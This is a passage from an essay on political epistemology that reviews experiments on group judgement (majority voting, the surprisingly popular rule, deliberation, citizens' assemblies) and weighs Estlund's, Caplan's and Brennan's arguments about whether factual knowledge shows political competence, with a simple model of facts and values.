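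A survey score is hard to turn into a measure of competence because it depends on which questions the survey asks. Suppose that voters get 90 percent right on ten easy questions about trade, such as whether a tariff applies to imports or exports, and 30 percent right on ten hard ones. Their score on the two sets together is 60 percent. Which of the three figures measures their competence depends on which questions matter for voting, and nobody has a list of those. Caplan advises economists to concentrate on the points where they disagree with the public. That is sensible for a teacher with limited time, but a survey that chose its questions this way would exaggerate how often the public is wrong.

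Comparing two groups' answers to the same question avoids part of this difficulty. Voters are far more likely than economists to see immigration as a major economic problem, whatever other questions a survey includes. But which group does better overall can still depend on who writes the test. Economists would easily beat steelworkers on comparative advantage, the theory of why countries gain by specialising. Steelworkers might well do better on how many of the people laid off when a mill closed ten years ago have since found steady work. Many economists got this question wrong in the case of trade with China.

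## Experiments in which groups vote or deliberate on questions with known answers

Researchers can measure how reliable a procedure is, at least on the questions they choose, by giving groups questions with known answers and marking what the groups decide. Surveys like Caplan's measure the competence of individuals, which doesn't show what they would decide together. Suppose that only one person in a group of five knows what a tariff does to prices. If the five vote straight away, the group will probably be wrong. If they talk first and the one who knows explains her reasoning, the group may well be right. In 2015 Schwartzberg urged epistemic democrats to test their models empirically.

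### Majority votes on easy and misleading questions

Morton, Piovesan and Tyran (2019), in *The dark side of the vote*, gave 291 students in Copenhagen 30 quiz questions, each with two possible answers. Most voted in groups of five, and each member earned money whenever the group's majority was right. Another 25 answered alone, and the researchers used their scores to sort the questions into 15 "easy" ones, which at least 60 percent of these students got right, eight "misleading" ones, which exploit common mistakes in reasoning and which no more than 40 percent got right, and seven "hard" ones.

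These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Questions | Individual votes | Majority of five | Majority of five after seeing how others voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 76 | 87 | 97 |
| Hard | 50 | 53 | 41 |
| Misleading | 36 | 28 | 8 |

Majority voting helped when most people were right and did harm when most were wrong, as the jury theorem predicts. Under Condorcet's formula, the majority of five independent voters is right 91 percent of the time if each voter is right 76 percent of the time, but only 25 percent of the time if each is right 36 percent of the time. The real groups came close to both figures.

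The students in the last column saw how popular each answer had been in earlier sessions, much as voters see opinion polls, and could then change their votes. This made the groups almost perfect on easy questions and almost always wrong on misleading ones. (The drop on hard questions could be due to chance.)

In another version, students learned what share of earlier voters had been right, but not which answer was right. Someone who hears that only 30 percent of people like her got a question right should vote against her first judgement. Dietrich hoped that people who were usually wrong would correct themselves. But the groups were right on only 29 percent of the misleading questions, almost the same as without the information. Individual voters improved from 36 to 40 percent, too little to change the groups' results. If people don't reverse their votes even when a researcher tells them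 that most people got the question wrong, voters who are never told are unlikely to do so.

Over all 30 questions, the groups were right 63 percent of the time and individuals 59 percent. This small advantage depends on the mix of easy and misleading questions, and nobody knows what that mix is for political questions. If two-thirds of the questions had been misleading and the rest easy, the same accuracy on each type would have given the groups a score of about 48 percent and individuals about 49 percent.

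### Recovering an answer that most people get wrong

The capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, but many people think it is Philadelphia, because Philadelphia is large and historically important. A majority vote often gives the wrong answer. In 2017 Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule that can find the right one. They ask people whether Philadelphia is the capital and how many others will say it is. The rule selects whichever answer is more popular than people predicted.

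To see why this works, suppose everyone believes that 95 percent of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital, and that 65 percent would say "yes" if it weren't. People who are unsure will predict something between 65 and 95 percent. Since Philadelphia isn't the capital, only 65 percent say "yes", which is fewer than most people predicted. "No" is therefore "surprisingly popular", even though only a minority chose it.

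In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and the prices of artworks. According to MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, it made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting. It also works on a single question, whereas Batchelder and Romney's method needs a long list of questions. Prelec, Seung and McCoy suggest using the rule for legal and historical disputes.

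The rule can fail if people misjudge each other. Suppose 6 percent of people think the moon landings were faked, but on average people guess that only 3 percent do. "Faked" is then surprisingly popular, so the rule picks it. For the rule to show whether the steel tariff is fair, people would need a good idea of how many voters would call it fair if it were fair, and how many would if it weren't, and it is hard to see how they could learn this.

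The rule also assumes that people answer honestly, as *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) points out. In a referendum, the tariff's supporters could make "yes" look surprisingly popular by all predicting that hardly anyone else would vote for it. Because the rule can pick the side with fewer votes, its success shows that crowds have useful knowledge, but not that majority voting finds it.

### Forecasting elections

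Who will win an election is a political question whose answer is known within days. The political scientist Andreas Murr used surveys asking British voters which party would win in their own constituency. He treated the respondents in each constituency as a small jury and found that the majority was right more often than the typical member. Condorcet's theorem therefore seems to apply in this case, where real voters judged a political question.

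Simple rules of thumb can also predict constituency results well. In the 2010 British election, someone who always named the party that won last time would have been right in about 80 percent of constituencies. A crowd has to beat that figure, not just 50 percent, to show much insight.

Andreas Graefe collected 217 surveys from 1932 to 2012 that asked Americans who they thought would win the presidential election. In 89 percent of the surveys, most respondents named the winner. Over the last hundred days before each election from 1988 to 2012, such surveys were more accurate on average than polls of voting intentions, prediction markets, experts and statistical models. But many people can make the same mistake, as in 2016, when most Americans expected Hillary Clinton to win.

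This is good evidence that ordinary people can combine what they know about their friends and neighbours, but weak evidence that they can choose a good government. Someone who correctly predicts that the steel tariff will win a referendum may not know what effects the tariff will have.

### Seeing other people's estimates

Voters rarely make up their minds alone, and several experiments have tested what happens when people see each other's answers. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the country recorded in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles in sessions of twelve and answered each question five times. After each round, they saw the group's average answer for some questions, all twelve answers for others, and no one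 else's answers for the rest. They earned money for accuracy, which gave them a reason not to agree with the others just to fit in.

When students in groups of twelve saw one another's answers, their estimates moved much closer together and they became more confident, but the group as a whole did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer was also more often near the edge of the group's range of estimates or outside it.

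How accurate the crowd looks also depends on how the researchers combine its answers. The students' first guesses about murders averaged 838, far above the true figure of 198, because a few people guessed extremely high. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to huge guesses, was 174. Over all six questions, the ordinary average was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in only 21 percent of cases. When the researchers used logarithms, which amounts to taking the geometric mean, the figure was 77 percent. A statistician might have chosen the geometric mean after seeing how lopsided the guesses were, but the researchers needed to know the answers to confirm that it worked.

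These results surprised other researchers. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites earlier experiments in which people gave better answers after seeing statistics or arguments from the rest of the group. One explanation for the conflict is that the effect depends on who changes their mind. In the earlier example, three people predict that the tariff will save 3,000, 4,000 and 11,000 jobs, an average of 6,000, and the truth is 5,000. If only the person who said 11,000 moves halfway to the average, the new average is about 5,170, which is much closer to the truth. If only the other two move halfway, the average rises to about 6,830.

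Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, found that social influence can improve a group's average answer when everyone has the same number of contacts. The people who are furthest off tend to revise their answers the most, which pulls the average towards the truth. If everyone instead watches one prominent person, the group's accuracy depends on whether that person is right. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, re-analysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of the network's shape depends on how people's first guesses are spread out.

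These findings make it hard to generalize about opinion polls or social media. *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (2025) states that social influence improves a group's average if it reduces individual errors by more than it reduces the diversity that lets errors cancel.

### Groups of like-minded partisans

In 2019 Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola tested people on factual questions that they had a political reason to get wrong, such as how much unemployment changed under President Obama and how much the number of undocumented immigrants had changed in ten years. They put people into all-Democrat or all-Republican groups and let them revise their answers after seeing those of other members.

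*Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (George Washington University, 2019) reports that individual answers became 35 percent more accurate in groups where nobody saw an answer from the other party. Democrats' and Republicans' answers also became more alike. Many political theorists would expect such groups to reinforce their members' prejudices.

This is encouraging, but a 35 percent improvement for individuals doesn't mean the groups' averages improved by as much. Suppose the three people predicting the tariff's effects all switched to their average of 6,000. Their average squared error would fall from 13.67 to 1 (in thousands, squared), even though the group's average would be as wrong as before. Some of the improvement in the partisan groups may have come from members moving closer together in this way.

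Politically mixed groups may do better still. *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2019) analysed millions of Wikipedia edits and found that politically diverse teams of editors wrote better articles than teams that were moderate or all on one side. But editors choose which articles to work on and whether to stay after an argument, so people who can't bear to work with their opponents probably leave. A country's voters can't be selected in this way.

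### Talking it through

The participants in these experiments on social influence mostly saw each other's answers without hearing the reasons for them. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) let people discuss the questions. They asked 5,180 people at a live event to estimate eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. The audience then split into groups of five, which had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

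The average of four groups' answers, from 20 people in total, had 49 percent less error than the average of 1,400 individual first guesses. Second guesses on questions that the groups had not discussed reduced the crowd's error by less than 3 percent, so having a second chance to think doesn't explain the improvement. The groups also did better than any of the seven simple rules the researchers tried, such as following the most confident member, so those rules don't explain it either. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants reported that they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together.

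When the researchers combined the answers of three or more groups, the result was better than the average of the members' first guesses. The answers of only one or two groups were no better than that average. Discussion made answers more alike within each group but more different between groups, so the groups' errors could cancel. This is a good reason to hold many separate discussions instead of one big one.

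In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 500 people in four-person online chatrooms. The groups' answers had about 39 percent less error than the averages of their members' first guesses. Groups tended to do better when they broke a question into parts. To estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower, for example, a group might compare it to a building with 100 floors, each about 3.5 metres high.

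A second experiment, with 240 people, tested whether this method caused the improvement. Groups told to break the question into parts did better than groups told to combine their first guesses. In a third experiment, with 160 people, the method helped more when people used it together than when they used it alone. Citizens could estimate what the steel tariff costs a household in the same way, by adding up the steel in the cars, fridges and buildings they pay for.

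Discussion helps even more with logic problems. In one puzzle, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. You have to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose E, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because only an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. When David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a version of this puzzle to 143 American students in 1998, 9 percent of those who worked alone solved it, compared with 75 percent of the groups of five or six.

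The psychologist Hugo Mercier thinks such results show that people are biased when they look for arguments of their own but fairly good at judging other people's. In 2014 Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Mercier found that a group member who had the right answer to a reasoning problem nearly always convinced the others, even if she was not the most confident. Hardly anyone who had the right answer gave it up after reading an argument for a wrong one.

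A logic problem has a proof that people can recognise once they hear it, but most political questions do not. If nobody can prove their answer, the group may just follow whoever sounds most certain. Research summarised in *Deliberation in Guesstimation* suggests that groups improve on individual estimates and forecasts only when the members who know more are also more confident. *You All Need to Hear This* (2026) combines a jury theorem with simulations and finds that the benefits of deliberation depend on how varied the members' initial evidence is.

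Hearing both sides also seems to help people judge accurately. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran five experiments in which a total of 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology. In one, people chose between two statements, read a short debate in which a different AI defended each statement, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent. Accuracy did not improve when people instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, whether true or false. In an experiment that combined several people's judgements in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 46 to 65 percent.

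We can learn little about the public from the low starting scores, because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to begin with a mistaken belief about the subject. We also don't know how far the learning carries over to other questions. When people answered a different question about the same subject after the debate, accuracy rose only from 51 to 58 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

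### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

Deliberative polls bring discussion closer to real politics. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the format, in which a random sample of citizens usually spends a weekend reading a briefing, talking in moderated small groups and questioning experts. Participants fill in the same questionnaire before and after.

Participants in deliberative polls usually answer more factual questions correctly at the end than at the start. Researchers who surveyed members of British Columbia's 2004 citizens' assembly, where 160 people spent most of a year studying electoral systems, also found that they learned a lot. This weakens the claim that ordinary people can't understand policy. But the factual questions in a deliberative poll usually cover subjects in the briefing, so the gains partly show that people remember what they just read. The gains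 don't show that the briefing covered the facts that mattered most.

Opinions change as well. At the first deliberative poll, held in Manchester in 1994 on crime, the share of participants who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight it fell from 57 to 38 percent. In a series of polls for Texas electricity companies between 1996 and 1998, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose on average from 52 to 84 percent.

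Criminologists could in principle check whether the new opinion about prison was more accurate than the old one, but nobody could check in the same way whether Texans ought to pay more for wind power. The participants knew more when they gave their second answer, which is a good reason to take it seriously. But people can learn true facts and still change their minds for a bad reason, such as wanting to please a moderator.

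A 2005 experiment in Colorado shows why a change of opinion after discussion does not prove that a group has moved toward the right answer. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about 60 people discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions in small groups. Groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal, and groups from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. If these questions have the same right answers in both cities, at least one city's groups must have moved away from them. Deliberative polls probably avoid much of this polarization because they use balanced briefings and mixed groups, while the Colorado groups had no balanced briefing and were deliberately one-sided.

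Supporters of citizens' assemblies sometimes point out that the public later agreed with an assembly's decision, but that doesn't show the decision was right. In 2017, 64 percent of the members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason. The next year, 66 percent of voters in a referendum voted to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly may have understood public opinion better than politicians did, but someone who thinks abortion is wrong will conclude that both votes were mistaken. Public support can also change while the proposal stays the same. In British Columbia, 58 percent of voters supported the assembly's proposed electoral system in 2005, just short of the 60 percent required, but only 39 percent supported it in 2009.

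*The epistemic advantages of representative deliberation* (Berger, Singer and colleagues, 2026) explores whether an assembly could decide better than the whole population, using a computer model in which some people deliberate on behalf of the rest. To test this idea on a real assembly, researchers would need to give it questions whose answers they could later check.

### Can biased individuals make good decisions together?

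These experiments support Farrell, Mercier and Schwartzberg's (2022) reply to critics of democracy such as Brennan and Caplan. In *Analytical Democratic Theory*, they argue that evidence of individual bias is not enough to show how groups will perform. A person who looks only for arguments on her own side will reason badly alone, but if she is in a group with someone who disagrees, each will look for the flaws that the other has missed.

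They also think critics have misread some of the evidence about individuals. Brennan, for example, cites Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people compared the lengths of lines after hearing several actors give an obviously wrong answer. Many went along with the actors at least sometimes, but hardly anyone did so when they could answer privately. Asch's participants mostly gave in to pressure rather than coming to believe that the wrong line was longer, and a secret ballot would remove that kind of pressure.

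Farrell, Mercier and Schwartzberg call for research into when groups succeed and when they fail. They don't conclude that groups generally decide well, and they criticize epistemic democrats who do, including Landemore, who wrote that if twelve jurors are smarter than one, so are 41 or 123. Farrell (2023) reprints their article in *No-Bullshit Democracy* with a list of trade-offs. A larger group can include more points of view, for instance, but its members communicate less well. A group also needs enough disagreement to catch mistakes, but enough common ground to have a useful conversation.

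They are right that we can't infer a group's performance from its members' biases alone. But the reply works much better for discussion than for voting. In Morton and colleagues' experiment, the groups voted without talking, and voting made individuals' mistakes on misleading questions worse. Most voters never take part in anything like a deliberative poll before an election. Caplan's evidence of shared mistakes therefore remains a serious problem for ordinary elections, even if voters could correct many of them in a well-run assembly.

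### From small groups to election campaigns

Most of these groups had between four and twelve members. The best evidence on larger ones comes from Mercier and Nicolas Claidière, who in 2022 had nearly 2,000 people discuss problems in groups of 22 to 212. Discussion improved the answers to logical and mathematical problems. On factual questions it improved individual answers and did not make the group's combined answer worse. Some groups also discussed ethical problems, but the researchers could not score those answers as right or wrong. These results are good evidence that discussion can help larger groups too, but even 212 people can meet in one room, while millions of voters rely on broadcasters, newspapers and politicians to pass arguments between them. Navajas and colleagues' crowd did well partly because its small groups argued separately. A national campaign loses some of that advantage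 when one speech or news report reaches nearly everyone.

The questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, were also unusually clear, and nobody stood to gain if the crowd got them wrong. In a campaign over the steel tariff, each side would choose which facts to mention, and a steel company could spend millions of dollars on advertisements.

Many of the experiments also rewarded accuracy. Becker warns that the partisan groups' success may have depended on their members wanting to be accurate, and that people who want to stir up controversy might behave differently. Even sincere voters may care more about supporting their side than about getting a number right.

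*Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends* (2017) reports an experiment on how party loyalty affects this kind of learning. Liberals and conservatives looked at a NASA graph of Arctic sea ice and predicted how much there would be in future. When they could see the average answers of people in a politically mixed network, both sides became more accurate and the gap between them disappeared. People learned less from each other, and the gap remained, when the screen also showed the logos of the Democratic and Republican parties, a reminder of party like the labels next to candidates' names on the ballot in most American elections.

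## Whether success on factual questions shows competence in politics

Researchers could mark the answers in these experiments because they could look up the height of the Eiffel Tower or the unemployment rate, but nobody can look up whether the steel tariff is fair. Still, people often test an instrument where they know the answers and then trust it where they don't. After Willard Libby and his colleagues developed radiocarbon dating in the 1940s, they tested it on wood from Egyptian tombs whose age historians already knew. The results were close, so archaeologists went on to date wood and charcoal of unknown age. If citizens do well on questions with known answers, perhaps we can similarly trust them on questions without known answers.

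We can call this inference, from reliability on factual questions to reliability on political questions that are partly moral, *transfer*. There is a good case for it. Most political choices rest partly on facts, and someone who doesn't know who pays for a tariff will struggle to judge whether it treats those people fairly. Some habits, such as listening to opponents and noticing when an argument doesn't follow, probably help with both kinds of question. Estlund makes a similar inference when he takes a good record on famines and wars as a sign that democracies do better than chance on other issues. Defenders of epistocracy also rely on transfer if they use a quiz about economics and government to decide who is fit to vote.

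Radiocarbon dating also shows how success on one kind of case can fail to transfer to another. Seashells come out several hundred years too old, because sea creatures build them partly from carbon that has spent centuries in the ocean. A laboratory can measure carbon as precisely in a shell as in wood, but tests on wood could not have revealed this source of error, because wood doesn't have it.

Success on factual questions is therefore evidence of competence on political ones only to the extent that people get both wrong for similar reasons. People get facts wrong because they haven't heard them, because a news report misled them, or because they would rather believe something else. They may get moral questions wrong for the same reasons, but also out of selfishness, prejudice or indifference to strangers. A quiz about steel prices will identify voters who never follow the news. But if it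 is a mistake to think that the jobs of foreign steelworkers don't matter, the quiz won't reveal that mistake in a voter who knows every price. Because some causes of error overlap, success on a factual test is some evidence of good moral judgement, but nobody knows how strong that evidence is.

Some tests meet the condition better than others. Partisans who estimate the change in unemployment under President Obama feel some of the pressure they would feel in an election. People who estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower don't, because the answer has no bearing on their politics. Success on the unemployment question is therefore better evidence about voters, though researchers can still score only the numerical estimate.

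Williams objects that experts who agree on the facts still often differ in their values, so at best only a few of them have the right values and at worst none do. He thinks this prevents both epistocrats and democrats from inferring political competence from success on factual questions. "Only a few" is too strong. If ten economists agree about every effect of a tariff but split seven to three on whether to adopt it, as many as seven of them may be right. But at least three must be wrong, so knowing the facts was not enough for them to reach the right answer.

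### Estlund's "whole test"

Caplan has suggested giving college graduates an extra vote, as Britain did until 1949, and letting a council of economists strike down laws. His evidence is that educated people and economists hold more accurate beliefs about the economy. Estlund gave three examples of the partly moral questions that a full exam for extra votes would have to include:

1. When is it right to risk American lives in a military operation overseas?
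2. How far should religious organisations and the government mix?
3. How much individual liberty, in marriage law or speech for instance, should a country give up to protect the traditional family?

Economists and graduates would do better than many other people on the factual part of the test. Estlund doubts that they would do better on the whole test, and only the whole test matters. For example, someone could know how to mobilise a country for war without knowing when to do it.

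Estlund also makes what he calls the demographic objection. People with expert knowledge tend to differ from everyone else in other ways, such as race, class, gender and religion, and these differences may harm their judgement more than the extra knowledge improves it. In the decades before 1949, racial justice was an urgent question in the United States, and college graduates were more often white, male and Protestant than the public. He finds it far from obvious that they would have handled it better by themselves.

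The first of Caplan's two answers was his finding that race, sex and income explain little of the gap between economists and the public. This supports his claims about economics, but it doesn't show whether economists have good moral judgement.

The second answer is stronger because it concerns a moral question on which nearly everyone now agrees. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset reported in 1960 that educated people were more tolerant, and later researchers confirmed this finding. Caplan infers that equal rights would probably have come years earlier if educated citizens had been in charge.

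He may be right, but we can't tell from the tolerance of graduates alone, because we also have to know whose votes would count for less. Suppose that 70 of every 100 adults in a state are white and 30 are black. All the black adults support equal rights, as do half of the 20 white graduates and 40 percent of the other 50 white adults, so overall support is 60 percent. If two of the black adults are graduates and only graduates may vote, support falls to 12 out of 22, or 55 percent. If graduates get an extra vote instead, it falls to 59 percent. White graduates in this example are more tolerant than other white people, as Caplan says, yet giving graduates more power makes the result worse, as Estlund feared. If 70 percent of white graduates supported equal rights, letting only graduates vote would instead raise support from 64 to 73 percent.

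Estlund's worry about traits that nobody has thought to measure applies here too. Researchers now know to adjust for race and sex, but many people in the 1930s would not have thought to do so. Estlund thinks public justification fails if a reasonable citizen could suspect that educated people today share some hidden moral bias, though he doesn't claim that they do.

A mere suspicion of hidden bias is weak evidence about who judges better, since the whole electorate could share a hidden bias too. But Caplan's surveys tested only the factual part of the exam, so they don't address doubts about the moral part.

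### A model of facts and values

A voter who is right about the facts can still vote the wrong way because of a moral mistake. Suppose that the right vote on the steel tariff depends on a factual question, whether the tariff would help the mill towns at the expense of the car-parts towns or the other way round, and a moral question, which of these towns the country should put first. If the tariff would help the mill towns and they should come first, the right vote is for the tariff. A voter who gets both questions right votes for it. So does a voter who gets both wrong, because she thinks that the tariff would help the car-parts towns and that they should come first. A voter who gets only one wrong votes against it.

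Let *f* be the probability that a voter gets the facts right and *v* the probability that she gets the values right. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the probability that she votes correctly is

fv + (1 − f)(1 − v).

With f = 0.8 and v = 0.6, this is 0.48 + 0.08, or 0.56. With v = 0.4 instead, it is 0.32 + 0.12, or 0.44. These are the results for some other values of f:

| Probability of getting the facts right | Correct votes if v = 0.4 | Correct votes if v = 0.6 |
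|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

Raising f from 0.8 to 0.9 makes voters more accurate if v is 0.6, but less accurate if v is 0.4, because people who want the wrong thing are better at getting it when they understand how the world works. In general, each extra percentage point of f changes accuracy by 2v − 1 points. To know whether better-informed voters would make better decisions, we would have to know whether v is above one half, and we have no set of correct answers to check that against.

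By the jury theorem, a large electorate of independent voters would almost certainly decide correctly if each voter had a 56 percent chance of being right, and wrongly if each had a 44 percent chance. But both electorates would get the same score on a factual quiz.

The share of people who vote correctly depends heavily on whether the two kinds of mistake are independent. If f is still 0.8 and v is still 0.6, but everyone who gets the facts wrong also gets the values wrong, then 60 percent of voters get both right and 20 percent get both wrong, so 80 percent vote correctly. If nobody makes both mistakes, only 40 percent vote correctly. So even a researcher who somehow knew f and v would also have to know how often the mistakes occur together.

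The model also relies on there being only two options. When parliament chooses among dozens of possible tariff schedules, two mistakes will rarely combine to produce the right choice, so accuracy will be close to fv, or 0.48 with f = 0.8 and v = 0.6. Knowing more facts always helps in this case, but only slightly if people's values are bad. With v = 0.4, raising f from 0.8 to 0.9 raises accuracy from 0.32 to 0.36. The worry that knowledge might make decisions worse is therefore most serious for yes-or-no referendums and elections between two candidates.

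### Does failing a factual test show more than passing one?

Voters' failure on factual questions might be strong evidence that they choose badly, even if success is weak evidence that they choose well. Similarly, a surgeon who can't find the liver is a bad surgeon, but being able to find it isn't enough to make a surgeon good.

The model supports this if failure means guessing. When f is 0.5, voters are right half the time whatever their values are. When f is 0.8, they could be right anywhere from 20 to 80 percent of the time, depending on v. We can therefore conclude, without settling any moral question, that voters who guess at the facts do no better than chance, but we can conclude very little about voters who know the facts.

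Caplan argues that voters are systematically wrong about economics, rather than guessing. Suppose voters have a probability f of being right about the facts and v of being right about values. If f is 0.3 and v is 0.4, they choose correctly between two options 54 percent of the time, because a factual error and a moral error cancel out. A critic who thinks the public is both misinformed and morally misguided therefore can't simply add the two complaints together when there are only two options. Factual errors do much more damage when there are many options, because a second error is unlikely to cancel the first. Accuracy then can't be much higher than f, so voters with an f of 0.3 will be wrong most of the time even if their values are perfect.

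This asymmetry matters for epistocracy because Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, bases his case on voters' failures. Estlund had accused epistocrats of an "expert/boss fallacy", inferring that people should rule because they know best ("You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"). Brennan accepts that knowledge doesn't entitle anyone to power, but argues that ignorance, irrationality and moral unreasonableness disqualify people from having it.

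Brennan's main analogy is with juries. If a jury ignores the evidence, decides by wishful thinking and conspiracy theories, or convicts a man because he is a Muslim, Brennan thinks the defendant has no duty to accept the verdict, even if it happens to be correct. Since elections also impose serious decisions on people by force, he concludes that citizens have a right to a competent electorate. One way to provide it would be an exam, rather like a driving test, on basic social science and the candidates.

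An exam that only has to identify people who would vote badly can rely on a weaker link between factual knowledge and political competence than one that has to identify the wise. But a person can fail the exam without guessing at the facts that matter for a particular vote. In one of Brennan's own examples, Sally knows nothing about the candidates but votes as her sister recommends, because she knows her sister is clever and reasonable. Sally would fail the exam, but she may still vote well.

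Which facts matter also depends on people's values. Brennan imagines one candidate who would help the economy but undermine civil liberties, and another who would protect civil liberties but cause a recession. Someone who thinks the threat to liberty is far more serious doesn't need to understand economics to choose between them. Brennan concedes that reasonable people could object to any exam on grounds like these, and that restricting the vote might therefore be unjust, but he argues that it would be less unjust than letting incompetent people exercise power over others.

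A more basic problem is that the exam would not detect people like the third jury, who convict a man for his religion but may understand the evidence. A racist who can explain inflation and name the cabinet would pass. By Brennan's own principle, these people should lose the vote just as much as the ignorant. If v matters as much as f, an exam that tests only f can leave an electorate that does worse than the one it replaced.

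### What people would want if they knew more

Political scientists can study the effects of ignorance without deciding which policies are right. They estimate *enlightened preferences*, which are what people would favour if they were better informed but otherwise unchanged. Caplan describes the method in a 2008 post for Econlib. A survey asks people factual questions about politics, such as how many senators each state has, and then asks what policies they want. It also records characteristics such as income, race, sex and party. Researchers estimate how opinions differ between well-informed and badly informed people who are otherwise similar, and use the result to calculate what everyone would want if they all scored very high on the factual questions.

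For example, take 1,000 people, half of them with high incomes and half with low incomes. The well informed include 300 of the high earners but only 100 of the low earners. Support for the tariff is as follows:

| | Well informed | Less informed |
|---|---|---|
| High earners | 30% | 50% |
| Low earners | 50% | 70% |

Overall, 52 percent support the tariff. If everyone thought like the well-informed people in their own income group, support would be 40 percent, which is the enlightened preference. If only the well informed could vote, it would be 35 percent. The further five-point drop reflects income rather than knowledge, because most well-informed people in the example are high earners.

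In *The Irrational Electorate*, Bartels describes applying the method to the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He found that voters' actual choices were about halfway between those they would have made if fully informed and those made by tossing a coin. The average voter's probability of supporting a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from that of a similar, fully informed voter.

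Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but the popular vote still differed from the fully informed result by an average of three points. Bartels reports in the abstract of the 1996 study that incumbent presidents did almost five points better, and Democratic candidates almost two points better, than they would have with fully informed voters. This is good evidence against the miracle of aggregation.

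Better information doesn't move opinion consistently to the left or the right. Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, analysed policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 American election surveys and found that the public looked more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would have if everyone had been well informed. On Econlib, Caplan summarises the wider research as showing that informed opinion would generally be more socially liberal and more favourable to free markets.

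Such results do not show that the informed choice is the right one. In the model, the method estimates what would happen if f rose while people's values stayed the same. If v is below one half, raising f would make their choices worse. A three-point gap shows how much ignorance changed an election, but not whether the change was for the better.

The statistics are also a problem, because people who know a lot about politics may differ from others in ways that the survey didn't record. They may be more trusting, or have more friends in government, and these differences could explain their opinions. Caplan gives the example of people who enjoy politics, who know more about it and may support public television because it shows the programmes they like. Teaching the names of senators to somebody who finds politics boring would probably not make her want to pay for public television. Opinions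 can also lead to knowledge. In 2011 the political scientist Matthew Levendusky argued that the usual method exaggerates the effect of information for reasons like these, and he got smaller estimates with methods that better accounted for differences between informed and uninformed people.

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide at random who receives the information. In 2001 Martin Gilens reported that people who had just been told that crime was falling were less likely to support more spending on prisons, and that people who were told how little of the budget went to foreign aid were less likely to support cutting that aid. The facts had the largest effect on people who already knew a lot about politics in general. A quiz about senators and judges is therefore a poor test of what someone knows about prisons, and even the "fully informed" people in these surveys may lack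 facts that would change their minds.

Other experiments have found much smaller effects. In a study published in 2000, James Kuklinski and his colleagues gave people in Illinois several facts about welfare, but the participants' views on welfare policy hardly changed. Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin later told Americans the true size of the immigrant population, which most people overestimate, and this did little to change their attitudes to immigration. The effect of information seems to depend on the subject and on which facts people learn, so a single estimate of the effect of "knowledge" can be misleading.

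These studies are a reason to think that ignorance changes some results in democracies, and that better news and teaching could change them again. They give less support to restricting the vote. *Who speaks for the people?* (Althaus 1996) found that well-informed Americans tend to be richer, older, white and male, so an electorate made up only of them would be like the 35 percent group in the example, not the 40 percent one. *Against Democracy* (Brennan 2016) discusses adjusting the votes statistically, which would avoid this bias as far as researchers can measure it. The adjustment can't correct for traits they don't measure, which were the ones that worried Estlund.

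One could still say that values can't be right or wrong. Richard Lau and David Redlawsk took each voter's party, policy views and opinions of the candidates as given, and asked only whether the voter chose the candidate who fitted them best. According to Bartels, about 70 percent did. Tulenheimo and Ronzitti (2024), in *Democracy and Knowledge*, discuss a related point by the philosopher Åsa Wikforss, that what people want is a matter of competence only if there are moral facts. If there are none, a good factual test could cover all of competence, and we wouldn't need to show that success on factual questions carries over to questions of value.

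But this position is awkward for an epistocrat. If nobody's values are better than anyone else's, there is no obvious reason why richer and older people's preferences should count for more just because they know more facts. The position is also awkward for many epistemic democrats, who would have to give up the claim that voters tend to find just policies and say only that voters are fairly good at getting what they want.

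### Does knowledge make people more partisan?

Knowledge might also affect how people reason, by making them better at correcting their party's mistakes or better at defending them. Bartels reports that in 1988 most strong Democrats said inflation had got worse under President Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5 to 4.1 percent. In 1996 most Republicans said the budget deficit had grown under President Clinton, although it had shrunk. Bartels reports that such partisan errors are often most common among people who are generally well informed about politics.

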